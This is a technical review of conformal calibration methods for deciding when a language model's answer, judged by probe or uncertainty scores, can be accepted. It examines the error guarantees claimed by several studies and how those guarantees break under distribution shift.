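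The experiments used seven open models on free-form trivia questions from TriviaQA and multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. The score was semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning, so these results are not about activation probes. The experiments compared the exact binomial limit with a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality, using 100 random splits into calibration and test data. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where the model was wrong on 12.5% of all questions.

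| Target | Limit used | Selective error | Acceptance rate | Splits with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Exact binomial | 9.1% | 83.3% | 0 |
| 10% | Hoeffding | 7.7% | 74.1% | 0 |
| 5% | Exact binomial | 3.7% | 39.0% | 4 |
| 5% | Hoeffding | none | none | 100 |

The exact limit is the better choice here, but neither limit can make up for a weak combination of model and score. Vicuna-7B was wrong on 41% of CommonsenseQA questions, and for a 5% target, neither limit produced a threshold on any split.

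The theorem does not cover the experiments, however. Dong and Shinnou say they used fixed-sequence testing and therefore left δ undivided. But their printed algorithm does not stop at the first failure. It goes through every score in the calibration set and keeps the last one that passes, so bad thresholds have many chances to pass.

The results for Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA show a possible consequence. With a 5% target and the exact limit, no threshold qualified in 86 of the 100 splits. In the other 14, the average selective error was 5.5%, above the target. Even a correct procedure could occasionally produce a result like this, because δ limits how often it returns a bad threshold across all calibration sets, including those where it returns nothing. When thresholds rarely qualify, those that do are more likely to have qualified by chance.

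The reported averages also cannot directly confirm the guarantee, which is that the error rate stays within the target for a share 1 − δ of calibration sets. The average can be below the target even when quite a few splits exceed it.

### Bounding selective error on average

A developer who would accept a guarantee on average, like that of split conformal prediction, can use the newer method in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026), which rewrites the selective error as a loss. The loss is 1 for accepting a wrong answer, 0 for accepting a right answer, and α for abstaining. The expected loss is at most α exactly when the selective error is at most α.

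This loss can rise with the threshold, since rejecting a right answer raises its loss from 0 to α. One general fix is to replace each loss with its highest value at that threshold or any stricter one. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), this keeps the guarantee for calibration sets of any size, while smoothing the average loss instead gives a guarantee only as the calibration set grows without limit. For selective error, the first fix makes the system always abstain, because every right answer then has a loss of α at every threshold and no threshold can satisfy the conformal formula.

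Angelopoulos instead picks the lowest threshold at which the selective error on the calibration set is at most α, and asks how far it would move if one example were missing. Let K be the largest such move, counted in ranks. The expected loss then exceeds α by at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

With 999 examples, a 5% target and an average K of 5, the excess is at most about 1 percentage point. Dividing by the acceptance rate converts this into a bound on the excess selective error, which is 1.6 points if the system accepts 60% of questions. Angelopoulos states the result without this division, but the definition of the loss seems to require it.

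K tends to be small when the score ranks answers well, because the error rate then crosses the limit at one clear point. It can be large when the error rate stays close to the limit over a wide range of thresholds, as it might with a weak probe. The developer must estimate the average K by resampling the calibration data, so in practice the guarantee depends on that estimate.

### Limiting how many correct answers the system rejects

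All these methods limit the wrong answers that the system accepts. In some settings, rejecting correct answers is the worse mistake, for instance when each rejected answer goes to a specialist for review. A developer can then calibrate on correct answers alone instead of wrong answers alone. With 199 correct answers and a 10% limit on the chance of rejecting a correct answer, the system rejects any answer that scores below the 20th smallest calibration score.

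Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use this approach to combine several scores. They work from the outputs of the model and not from its hidden layers, partly because many providers do not expose those layers. For each score, they compare the new question with calibration questions that the model answered correctly. The conformal p-value is

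(1 + number of calibration scores at least as suspicious as the new one) / (1 + n)

The method sorts a question's p-values from smallest to largest and flags the question if any of them is at or below a cutoff that depends on its position. Suppose there are four scores and the developer wants to flag at most 10% of correctly answered questions. Leaving out a small safety margin, the method flags a question if its smallest p-value is at most 1.2%, or if all four are at most 4.8%, with intermediate cutoffs for two or three. One very suspicious score or several moderately suspicious ones can therefore trigger a flag. With a large enough calibration set, the 10% limit holds for a share 1 − δ of calibration sets.

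Li and colleagues count a question as correctly answered only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers overlap enough with the reference wording. The bound therefore covers only questions that the model answers correctly almost every time, and leaves out correct answers to other questions.

This procedure does not limit how many wrong answers the system accepts. A score unrelated to correctness would flag about 10% of both right and wrong answers, so about 90% of wrong answers would pass.

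A developer can also set one threshold from wrong answers and another from right answers. If the probe separates the two groups well enough, a single cut-off satisfies both error limits. Otherwise, accepting or rejecting the answers that score between the two thresholds would break one of the limits, so those answers need some other check.

### A valid threshold that is useless

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) shows that a system can meet a limit on wrong answers and still reject many right ones. The study covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search system supplies. Sinha's detector looked for hallucinated answers, meaning those the documents do not support. It combined measures of similarity between the answer and the documents with a model that judges whether one text follows from another.

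Sinha calibrates only on hallucinated answers, so the guarantee bounds the false-accept rate. The target was to flag 95% of hallucinated answers. Read literally, though, Sinha's formula for the guarantee bounds the joint error.

| Dataset | Hallucinated answers flagged | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with swapped-in answers | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 88% |
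| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |

The false-accept rate is close to 5% in every row. On Natural Questions, where Sinha made the hallucinations by taking answers from other questions, the detector accepted every faithful answer. On HaluEval, which contains more plausible errors written by ChatGPT, it accepted none. The only HaluEval answers it let through were the 5.5% of hallucinated ones that it missed, so the selective error was 100%. (The WikiBio figure is less certain, because 92% of the texts in that dataset were hallucinated and few faithful ones were left to test.)

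Sinha calls the HaluEval guarantee "technically satisfied but operationally meaningless". Loosening it to require flagging only 80% of hallucinated answers helped little, because the detector still flagged 90% of faithful ones.

None of these scores is an activation probe. The most similar method in the study is a detector based on the model's attention patterns, which approximates a published method and also flagged every faithful answer. However, GPT-4o-mini caught 67% of hallucinated answers and flagged 7% of faithful ones when prompted to judge the same kind of answers without conformal calibration. Sinha estimates that the similarity scores would have flagged about 78% of faithful answers at the same detection rate.

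## Conformal probes that have been built and tested

Several research groups have calibrated thresholds for activation probes, either to classify supplied statements or to predict how a model's own reply will turn out. These thresholds support different guarantees, even though they look similar. In two cases, the published guarantee is stronger than the calibration step justifies.

### Sorting statements into true, false and neither

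Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad apply split conformal prediction in its standard form. Their probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), classifies statements as true, false or neither. "Neither" is for statements that the model cannot have learned anything about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad created these statements by inventing cities, medicines and words.

Most truth probes read only the last token's activation. sAwMIL reads every token's activation, because a statement may become true or false before its end. "The city of Riga is in Latvia." becomes true at "Latvia", and the model may not carry that information on to the full stop. Each label covers a whole statement, so training has to find the informative tokens. It uses two support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that separate two groups by the widest possible gap. The first learns which tokens set the positive statements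 apart. The highest-scoring tokens in the final part of those statements then get a positive label, every other token gets a negative one, and the second trains on the individual tokens.

The researchers train one such probe for each of the three labels and convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The nonconformity score of a candidate label y is

(1 − (p_y − highest probability among the other labels)) / 2

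where p_y is the probability of y. If the probabilities are 0.70 for true, 0.20 for false and 0.10 for neither, the nonconformity scores are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80. With an error level of 10% and a threshold of 0.4, this statement would get the set {true}. As before, only a set with exactly one label leads to a verdict.

Only the most probable label can score below 0.5. If the threshold is below 0.5, a set therefore contains at most one label, and every abstention comes from an empty set. If the threshold is above 0.5, a set always contains at least one label, and every abstention comes from a set with several. For example, probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 give nonconformity scores of 0.475, 0.525 and 0.65, so the set is empty at a threshold of 0.4 and {true, false} at a threshold of 0.6. With this formula, an empty set means that the two leading labels are nearly tied, which can happen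 with an ordinary statement, although Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad interpret it as a sign that the statement is too unusual to classify.

The probe was tested on 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, using three datasets of 6,900 to 8,500 statements. Each dataset had 1,327 to 1,628 calibration statements. If these were independent, the coverage of a single threshold would typically be within about one percentage point of its average. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because most statements appear with their negation.

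In 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, sAwMIL had a higher Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect classification, about 0 for guessing) than a three-label support vector machine trained on the last token. It also did better than the alternatives on datasets it was not trained on.

The main results report how well the probe classifies but not its coverage, meaning how often its prediction sets contained the right label. If the procedure was carried out correctly, the theorem guarantees the target coverage on average for test statements from the same dataset. The theorem does not apply to a different dataset, so coverage there would have to be measured.

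The 90% guarantee is also an average over the three labels, weighted by their shares of the dataset. Invented statements make up about 14% of the medical dataset and 41% of the word dataset. A probe could miss far more than 10% of the invented statements and still meet its target, as long as it did better on the other statements. A developer who expects a different mix of statements would need a separate threshold for each label.

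### A two-label probe and invented cities

For the test in which a two-label probe gave confident verdicts on invented cities, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated 500 city names with a program that learns which letters tend to follow one another in real names. They removed any name that appeared in a geographical database or that a web search matched to a real city within one or two letters, which left 219. They produced 138 invented countries the same way and paired cities with countries at random.

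Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a mean-difference probe like that of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, but adjusted for how much activations vary in each direction. It read the last token at layer 13 of Llama 3 8B, where it performed best. They calibrated it on real cities for 90% coverage, using the exponential nonconformity score.

Among real statements, the probe separated true from false well, but it put most invented statements in the "true" or "false" region instead of giving them an empty set. Two-label probes often made the same mistake with the other models and datasets.

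Calibration did not help because of the nonconformity formula. With a threshold of q, the set contains "true" if exp(−s) is at most q, meaning the probe score s is at least −ln q. It contains "false" if s is at most ln q. For an accurate probe, q is below 1, so the set is empty only when s is between ln q and −ln q. If q is 0.5, an invented city gets an empty set only if its score is between −0.69 and 0.69.

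The coverage guarantee did not extend to the invented statements, and no threshold could have labelled them correctly, since the only labels were "true" and "false". But the result counts against Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's suggestion that the conformal step helps to recognise statements from a different distribution.

The three-label probe handles invented statements better, but it was trained on statements of the same kind. Its success shows that a probe can learn to recognise names from this generator. Real gaps in a model's knowledge may look different, and the researchers call for tests on more natural examples.

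The comparison is also slightly unfair to the two-label probes, because the evaluation records their abstentions as "neither". At 90% coverage, even a probe that never put a real statement on the wrong side of the plane would give an empty set for about 10% of real statements, and each would count as an error. The three-label support vector machine had no conformal step, so it made no errors of this kind.

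In another example, the researchers put a false statement inside a longer prompt and read the mean-difference probe at each token. The probe correctly classified the statement as false at its full stop, but switched to "true" at the question mark that ended the prompt. It also produced confident scores on words such as "the" and "city", before the words formed a claim. A threshold calibrated at one token position therefore may not work at another.

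### Predicting what a model will do

A probe can also predict how a model will respond before the model writes anything. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the activation of the last input token, mostly at layer 18 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. They used the probes mainly to save computation. Models often answer questions more accurately when they first write out their reasoning, but the extra tokens take time and money. If the probe confidently predicts the answer the model will reach, the system returns that answer at once. Otherwise, the model reasons as usual.

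The label is the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Ashok and May call the probe's accuracy on this label "consistency", so a probe with perfect consistency would reproduce all the model's mistakes.

On 27 datasets covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topics, toxicity and fact-checking, the system reduced the computation needed for generation by 65% on average. The smallest reduction was 4.7%. Accuracy rose by 0.46 percentage points on average and fell by 1.34 points in the worst case. The average rose probably because the probe tends to mispredict the model on questions the model gets wrong anyway, so some of the probe's mistakes produce right answers. Final accuracy can therefore look good even when the probe often fails to predict the model.

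Ashok and May used the same method to predict other behaviour:

- **Refusals and abstentions.** The probes made a prediction on 15% to 83% of test prompts, depending on the dataset, and over 90% of those predictions were right.
- **Format errors.** When the model had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, consistency fell as low as 84% on one dataset, and on another the probe made no predictions at all.
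- **Low-confidence answers.** The probes typically made a prediction on only about 4% of questions.

However, their probes were near chance at predicting whether the model would choose an *incorrect* answer to a multiple-choice question. They suggest that a linear probe can only find what the activations already encode, and that a model without the relevant knowledge may not encode that it is wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes did predict errors in advance, but mainly on factual questions. Success at predicting a model's choices is therefore weak evidence that a probe can support a rule for accepting correct answers.

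### Whether an accuracy cut-off carries a guarantee

Ashok and May describe two ways to set a threshold. The first is standard split conformal prediction, with 1 minus the predicted probability as the nonconformity score. For this version, they state their guarantee that each prediction is right with probability at least 1 − α.

The experiments instead use the lowest cut-off for which at least 90% of the probe's validation-set predictions with probabilities at or above it are correct. If no cut-off qualifies, the system always leaves the answer to the model.

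The guarantee for the first rule does not transfer to the second. A conformal set with 90% coverage must contain the right label for 90% of all questions. On the eight multiple-choice datasets, the probes made a prediction on only 37% of test questions on average, so their single-label predictions could have been right on at most 37%. The notation obscures this difference because α is 0.9 in the experiments and means the required accuracy, while under the stated guarantee the same value would ensure only that predictions are right at least 10% of the time.

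The cut-off rule also does not account for chance. If ten validation predictions reach a cut-off and nine are right, the cut-off qualifies. The binomial calculation in the previous section gives a 95% upper limit of 39% on its error rate. With 100 predictions and 90 right, the limit is still 16%. These limits apply to a cut-off fixed in advance, but this rule searches through many cut-offs and keeps the most lenient one that passes.

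The rule is essentially the one that Angelopoulos later analysed for selective error, so it has a weaker guarantee, which is the same bound on the average excess. Suppose there are 1,000 validation questions, the system predicts on 37% of them, and leaving out one example would move the threshold by at most five ranks on average. The error rate among its predictions could then exceed 10% by at most about 2.4 percentage points on average.

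Someone who wants a firm limit on the error rate can replace the cut-off rule with fixed-sequence testing. Certifying a 10% error limit at 95% confidence takes at least 29 predictions at the first cut-off tested, even if all of them are right. This would rule out cut-offs that pass on a few lucky predictions, but it might also prevent any early answers for the behaviours on which the probes are rarely confident.

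### Early stopping on unfamiliar datasets

Ashok and May also tested their probes on datasets not used for training or calibration. For each multiple-choice and sentiment dataset, they trained and calibrated on all the other datasets for the same task. On average, the saving was 81% and accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the saving was 68% and accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

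The larger average saving could result from an overconfident probe, since a system saves more when more of its predictions clear the cut-off. The drop in accuracy fits that explanation. But the 65% average covers all 27 datasets and the 81% average covers only two kinds of task, so part of the difference could come from the choice of datasets. Separating the two explanations would require checking, on each held-out dataset, whether the share of early predictions that matched the model's eventual answer met the 90% target. Final accuracy cannot replace that check, since the model's own mistakes can hide the probe's.

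*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to decide when a model should stop reasoning. As the model reasons, the probes use its hidden representations to estimate when the reasoning has stopped adding anything new. On three reasoning models and four datasets, the method preserved performance while using up to 60% fewer reasoning tokens on familiar data and up to 20% fewer on unfamiliar data. These are the largest reductions, so they do not show what a typical user would save.

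Smaller savings on unfamiliar data are safer, because a rule that stops less often when the data change loses efficiency, while one that stops more often may lose accuracy without any visible warning. The averages and best cases don't prove that a rule will stop less often on the next dataset.

### Fixing the acceptance rate

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* uses conformal calibration to decide whether a model should answer. The developer chooses how often the model answers, and the method gives a lower bound on how often those answers are correct.

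The confidence score is based on how activations change between layers. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which the researchers treat as the main store of factual knowledge. They measure how much this block contributes to the activation, how far the activation's direction changes between layers, and how closely the activation aligns with directions typical of correct and of incorrect answers. For a model with L layers, this gives 8L − 4 numbers per generated token. The method reduces these to two distances, one to the tokens of past correct answers and one to those of past incorrect answers. A classifier built from decision trees combines the distances with the model's token probability, and the method averages the results over the answer to get an uncertainty score.

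The method sets its threshold by applying the usual conformal quantile to the uncertainty scores of all n calibration answers, right or wrong. The system gives a new answer only if its uncertainty score is no higher than the threshold. Because this step uses no correctness labels, it controls only the acceptance rate. The guarantee holds for that rate, so with α at 30%, the system answers 70% of questions on average, or very slightly more.

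The limit on correctness starts from Bayes' rule:

P(correct | accept) = P(accept | correct) × P(correct) / P(accept)

The method replaces P(accept) with its upper limit and P(accept | correct) with a conformal lower limit. For P(correct) it uses c/n, the share of calibration answers that were correct, with exchangeability as the justification. But exchangeability only implies that P(correct) equals the average of c/n over calibration sets, and c/n in any one set can be higher or lower.

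Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model is right on 60% of questions, the uncertainty score is unrelated to correctness, and there are 100 independent calibration answers. Accepted answers are then right 60% of the time whatever the threshold. If the threshold is the highest calibration score, the system accepts nearly every answer. With 61 correct calibration answers, the formula then gives a lower limit of 60.02%, which is already above the true rate, and with 70 it gives 69%. At least 61 are correct in about 46% of calibration sets, and in those the supposed lower limit is too high.

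The lower limit on P(accept | correct) has a similar problem. A conformal limit holds for a level chosen in advance, but here the method calculates the level from the same calibration answers. The level is the number of correct calibration answers that the threshold accepts, divided by c + 1.

The formula's "guaranteed" accuracy is essentially the observed accuracy with a very small deduction. Suppose there are 999 calibration answers, 600 of them correct, and the threshold accepts 700, of which 525 are correct. The observed accuracy of the accepted answers is 75.0%, and the formula gives 74.8%. This is a reasonable estimate and should be close to the truth on average, but it makes almost no allowance for an unlucky calibration set.

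If the answers are independent draws, the binomial limit from the previous section solves this problem. It needs no correction for testing many thresholds because the labels play no part in choosing the threshold. Strictly, the one calibration answer exactly at the threshold should be left out of the count. In this example, the 95% lower limit on accuracy would be about 72%.

The researchers tested their formula with Gemma 3 4B on simple questions from Wikidata, an online database. Their score used only token probabilities. Measured correctness was above the limit at every threshold they show. This check cannot detect the problem if the measurements are averages over many splits, because the formula is roughly right on average.

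### What the 75% figure means

Answers accepted using the geometry score were correct 75.0% of the time on average across six datasets, the highest figure among the methods compared. This measured average is not a guaranteed minimum. An error rate of one in four may be too high for users who rely on the answers without checking them.

The score ranked answers better than most alternatives. The table shows its AUROC with Gemma 3 4B, alongside that of the best of eight other confidence scores on each dataset.

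| Dataset | Geometry score | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Simple Questions (Wikidata) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| SciQ | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The geometry score's lead varied across models. With Llama 3.2 3B, the geometry score reached 0.78 on GSM8K, against 0.77 for plain token probabilities, and only equalled the best alternative on Natural Questions. Because the geometry score has a trained component and most of the alternatives do not, the researchers also trained the same kind of classifier on top of the alternatives. This often made the alternatives slightly worse, so the geometry score's advantage does not come from the extra training alone.

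The grading process could make the reported correctness too high. One model first compares each answer with the reference, and the answer passes if their similarity exceeds 0.8. Two stronger models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, then review only the answers that failed, and an answer passes if both label it correct. This second step can change "wrong" to "correct" but never the reverse. The same kind of one-sided review at first misled Liu and colleagues in their text-to-SQL study.

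The experiments also drew the calibration and test questions from the same dataset, so the results don't show how the threshold performs on questions from a new source. The researchers use "out-of-distribution" to mean questions that the model answered incorrectly, not questions from a new source.

### Better abstention without an error limit

A probe can improve abstention without any conformal step. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studies Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The paper's correctness probes use logistic regression to predict whether the answer will be right, based on activations from three layers on all four passes (24,576 numbers in total).

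When the probe decided which 30% of answers to withhold, accuracy on the remaining 70% rose by 4.2 percentage points. This gain was measured at only one acceptance rate and does not bound the error that future users will see. It also depends on what other information is available. Once the model had produced several answers to the same question, a probe on the early reasoning gave no measurable improvement over checking how well those answers agreed.

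The study tested what such a probe detects by limiting it to the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in replies that had not yet stated an answer. On a set of synthetic logic puzzles, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token confidence. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, the probe alone reached 0.683, while a baseline that combined token confidence with simple facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in its proof, reached 0.681. Much of the probe's apparent skill could therefore come from recognising hard questions.

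Puzzle difficulty does not fully explain the probe's performance. In 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time. But a simple classifier that read the visible words did as well on those pairs, and the same test was inconclusive on GSM8K and on a second version of the model. A developer who has the text of the early reasoning may not need activations.

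A limit on reply length can distort the labels used to calibrate a probe like this. In the study, the model answered 60.6% of GSM8K questions correctly with a limit of 224 tokens per reply. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of its readable answers were correct. Many of the replies labeled wrong under the shorter limit had simply been cut off. If a developer calibrates on wrong answers from the shorter limit and then deploys the system with the longer one, the threshold is based largely on cut-off replies, which are now rare, and the guarantee no longer applies.

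Repeated answers to the same question need the same care as paraphrases of one claim. The study sampled four answers per puzzle, and these tend to succeed or fail together, so a developer should calibrate on just one randomly chosen answer per puzzle.

### The systems compared

The table lists the guarantee that each calibration step supports when calibration and test questions are exchangeable. This sometimes differs from the guarantee its designers state.

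| System | Reads | Predicts | Sets the threshold by | Promise supported | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | Every token of a supplied statement | True, false or neither | Split conformal calibration at 10% | 90% marginal coverage | Better classification than a last-token probe in 46 of 48 cases |
| Mean-difference probe, by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | Last token of a supplied statement | True or false | Split conformal calibration at 10% | 90% marginal coverage on real statements only | Confident verdicts on most statements about invented cities |
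| Early-answer probes, by Ashok and May | Last token of the input | The model's eventual answer or behaviour | Lowest cut-off with 90% accuracy on validation data | Approximate limit on average selective error, if the cut-off is stable | 65% lower cost on 27 datasets, with at most 1.34 points of accuracy lost |
| *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* | Changes in activations across layers for each generated token | Whether the model's answer is correct | Conformal quantile of all uncertainty scores | Acceptance rate; correctness is only estimated | 75.0% of accepted answers correct on average |
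| *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* | Three layers on each of four passes | Whether the model's answer is correct | Fixed acceptance rate of 70% | No error limit | 4.2 points higher accuracy on accepted answers |

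## How the guarantee fails when test questions differ from calibration questions

Every guarantee in the table above assumes exchangeability. If the test questions come from a different source than the calibration questions, the system keeps accepting and rejecting answers at the same threshold. Its error rate, however, can be well above or well below the target, and you can't tell which from the calibration data alone.

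### The step of the proof that breaks

The proof for 199 wrong calibration answers assumed that a new wrong answer is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. This is true only if wrong answers to test questions score like wrong answers to calibration questions. If they tend to score higher, they land in the top places more often, and the system accepts more than 10% of them.

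Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the failure more exactly. Suppose someone sees all 200 answers but does not know which one is new. Each is equally likely to be the new one if the answers are exchangeable. After a shift, an answer's probability of being the new one depends on how common its kind is in use relative to calibration. If wrong answers about tax law are three times as common in use as in calibration, and wrong answers about geography are equally common in both, each wrong tax answer among the 200 is three times as likely to be the new one as each wrong geography answer.

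For a threshold t, the error rate in use is the share of the new distribution that lies above it:

false-accept rate in use = P(score > t, given a wrong answer in use)

Suppose the scores of wrong calibration answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.28 then accepts 10% of them. If the scores of wrong answers to the test questions are all higher by 1, the same threshold accepts 39% of them. If they are all lower by 1, it accepts about 1%, and probably rejects many right answers too. More calibration answers from the original source would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the 1.28 threshold more precise.

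Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that nobody can know the direction of the coverage error in advance without further assumptions. They also show the failure in two and a half years of records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. Standard conformal prediction with a 90% target covered 85.2% of the true values. When they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, coverage was 89.9%. Most of the shortfall came in the middle of the period, when the transfers were harder to predict, and coverage later recovered.

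### A worked example with two domains

In this example, a system answers trivia and maths questions, and its probe has a threshold of 0.70. The system accepts 5% of wrong trivia answers and 25% of wrong maths answers, and both rates stay fixed.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Share of wrong answers in calibration | Share of wrong answers in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| Maths | 25% | 25% | 75% |
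| **Both together** | | **10% accepted** | **20% accepted** |

In calibration, the false-accept rate is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 25% = 10%, which meets the target. In use, it is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 25% = 20%. If users asked only trivia questions, it would be 5%, and the threshold would be stricter than necessary.

The table shows shares of wrong answers, which can change by more percentage points than the shares of questions. Suppose the model gets 20% of trivia questions and 60% of maths questions wrong. The calibration column describes a set that is 90% trivia and 10% maths, and the other column describes an even split. Between the two sets, maths rises from 10% to 50% of the questions and from 25% to 75% of the wrong answers.

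Other error rates suffer more. If the system accepts 70% of right answers in both domains, 1,000 questions give these results:

| | Calibration mix | Mix in use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 240 | 400 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 24 | 80 |
| All answers accepted | 556 | 500 |
| Joint error rate | 2.4% | 8.0% |
| Selective error | 4.3% | 16.0% |

The selective error almost quadruples while the acceptance rate falls from 56% to 50%. Someone who monitored only the acceptance rate might conclude that the system had become slightly more selective.

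The developer could calibrate a separate threshold for each domain. The false-accept rate would then be at most 10% on average within each domain, so a change in the mix of trivia and maths questions could not push it above the target. This requires enough wrong answers from each domain, and it offers no protection if users start asking about law.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that needs no assumption about the data. It uses the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. For a threshold based on n wrong answers, the result becomes

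false-accept rate ≤ α + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1)

The term d₁ is the total-variation distance between the distributions of two lists. The first list is the n calibration scores followed by the new score, and the second is the same list with the new score and the first calibration score swapped. The other terms are defined the same way, swapping the new score with each of the other calibration scores. If the scores are exchangeable, no swap changes the list's distribution, so every term is 0 and the usual guarantee returns. When there are no ties, a matching result limits how far the rate can fall below the target. Small departures from exchangeability therefore cause only small errors in either direction.

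The formula also covers data that change over time or depend on one another. A simpler limit applies when all calibration answers are independent draws from one distribution and the new answer comes from another. If the distance between the two distributions is d, the probability of any event differs between them by at most d, so the false-accept rate is at most α + d.

In the two-domain example, half of the wrong answers have moved from trivia to maths. If no question belongs to both domains, d is 0.5 and the false-accept rate is at most 60%, while the true rate is 20%. The limit is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which the probe accepts no wrong trivia answers and all the wrong maths answers that replace them.

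Comparing scores instead of whole questions gives a tighter limit, since very different questions can have similar scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) goes further and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the shares of scores below each possible cut-off. Suppose the shares of wrong trivia and wrong maths answers above any cut-off differ by at most 30 percentage points. Moving half of the wrong answers from one domain to the other can then change the overall share above the cut-off by at most 15 points, so the false-accept rate is at most 25%.

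These limits depend on the distance between the calibration scores and the scores in use, which is unknown. Estimating it for wrong answers requires labelled answers from the new source, and a developer who had those could measure the false-accept rate directly. The limits also don't show whether the actual rate is above or below the target. Because the distance is added to the target, a distance of 5 percentage points matters little for a 30% target, but with a 1% target it could raise the false-accept rate to 6%.

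Barber and colleagues say that the result is meaningless when the distances are very large, and that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for data unlike anything in the calibration set. They leave open whether a user could tell from the data whether coverage is likely to hold.

### Changes in the questions, in correctness and in the scoring

In the two-domain example, the mix of questions changed, but each question had the same chance of a correct answer as before. This is called covariate shift. If the developer knows how the mix has changed, and the calibration set includes every kind of question that users ask, reweighting the calibration answers can correct the threshold.

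The chance that an answer is correct can change even when the model's activations stay the same. Suppose a model answers questions about who holds public office, and an election replaces many of the officeholders. The model gives the same answers with the same activations, so the probe assigns the same scores, but some of the answers are now wrong.

Suppose the model got 200 of 1,000 such questions wrong before the election, and the system accepted 20 of the wrong answers and 600 of the right ones. If 40 of those 600 answers are now out of date, the system accepts 60 of 240 wrong answers, and the false-accept rate has risen from 10% to 25%. The questions and scores have not changed, so detecting the change requires fresh labels.

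This kind of change can also arise from a new mix of questions, because a probe score omits most of the differences between questions. With the trivia-trained probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, for example, an answer about a city is more likely to be right if its score is high, but the score is a poor predictor of whether an answer to a GSM8K problem is right. The six models answered between 11% and 44% of the GSM8K problems correctly, so a high-scoring mathematics answer may well be wrong. A developer who compares only the scores from the two sources would not detect this change.

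The scoring can also change. A probe at the last token reads an activation that depends on all the text before it, so a new system prompt, a retrieved document or a longer conversation can change the same question's score. A model update can too. If a new instruction raised every score in the bell-curve example by 1, the false-accept rate would rise from 10% to 39% with the same questions and answers. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that peer influence can push a language model's coverage below its target even when the questions stay the same. Reweighting by question cannot correct this, because the questions have not changed.

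All of these changes can happen in a single release. When a company launches its assistant in a new country, users may ask different questions, the correct answers to legal questions may differ, and the company may add instructions to the prompt.

### Related questions and selected questions

Users often ask several questions about the same topic. Suppose the probe accepts every wrong answer on one topic in ten and no wrong answers on the others. If users choose topics at random, the false-accept rate is 10%, as guaranteed. But the guarantee covers only the average over topics. If someone asks twenty questions about one topic, the system will accept either all of the model's wrong answers or none of them.

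Dependence between questions can also break exchangeability, for instance when calibration questions come from one week's news and test questions from the next. The scores may be less affected than the questions. Barber and colleagues give a regression example in which the inputs form a time series but the noise in the outcomes is independent. Swapping two examples can noticeably change the distribution of the inputs, but with enough data it barely changes the distribution of the prediction errors, so coverage is nearly intact.

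Selection is harder to notice, because each question may look ordinary. People may turn to the system only after a web search has failed, so it receives harder questions than a random sample of their interests would contain. They may also rephrase a question until they get an answer. If the model answers every wording incorrectly and each wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of being accepted, a user who tries up to three wordings has a 27% chance of receiving an accepted wrong answer.

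Developers can also create a mismatch through how they choose calibration questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose datasets on which their models had middling accuracy, so that they would have plenty of both right and wrong answers for training. This makes sense for studying probes, but a calibration set chosen the same way would not represent the questions a service receives if its users mostly ask easy ones.

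### Studies that measured error under a shift

Few studies have measured what happens to a conformal guarantee when the domain changes. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) does so using Layer-Wise Information, a score based on a model's internal layers. Unlike a trained probe, this score does not require a classifier trained on correctness labels.

The method samples up to 50 answers to each question. At every layer, it uses the model's output step to turn the hidden state into token probabilities, once with the question in the prompt and once without it. The score measures how much the question raises the log-probability of the sampled answer, summed over the layers. The method then rescales this score within each question, averages it over samples that give the same answer, and combines it in equal parts with the share of samples that gave that answer.

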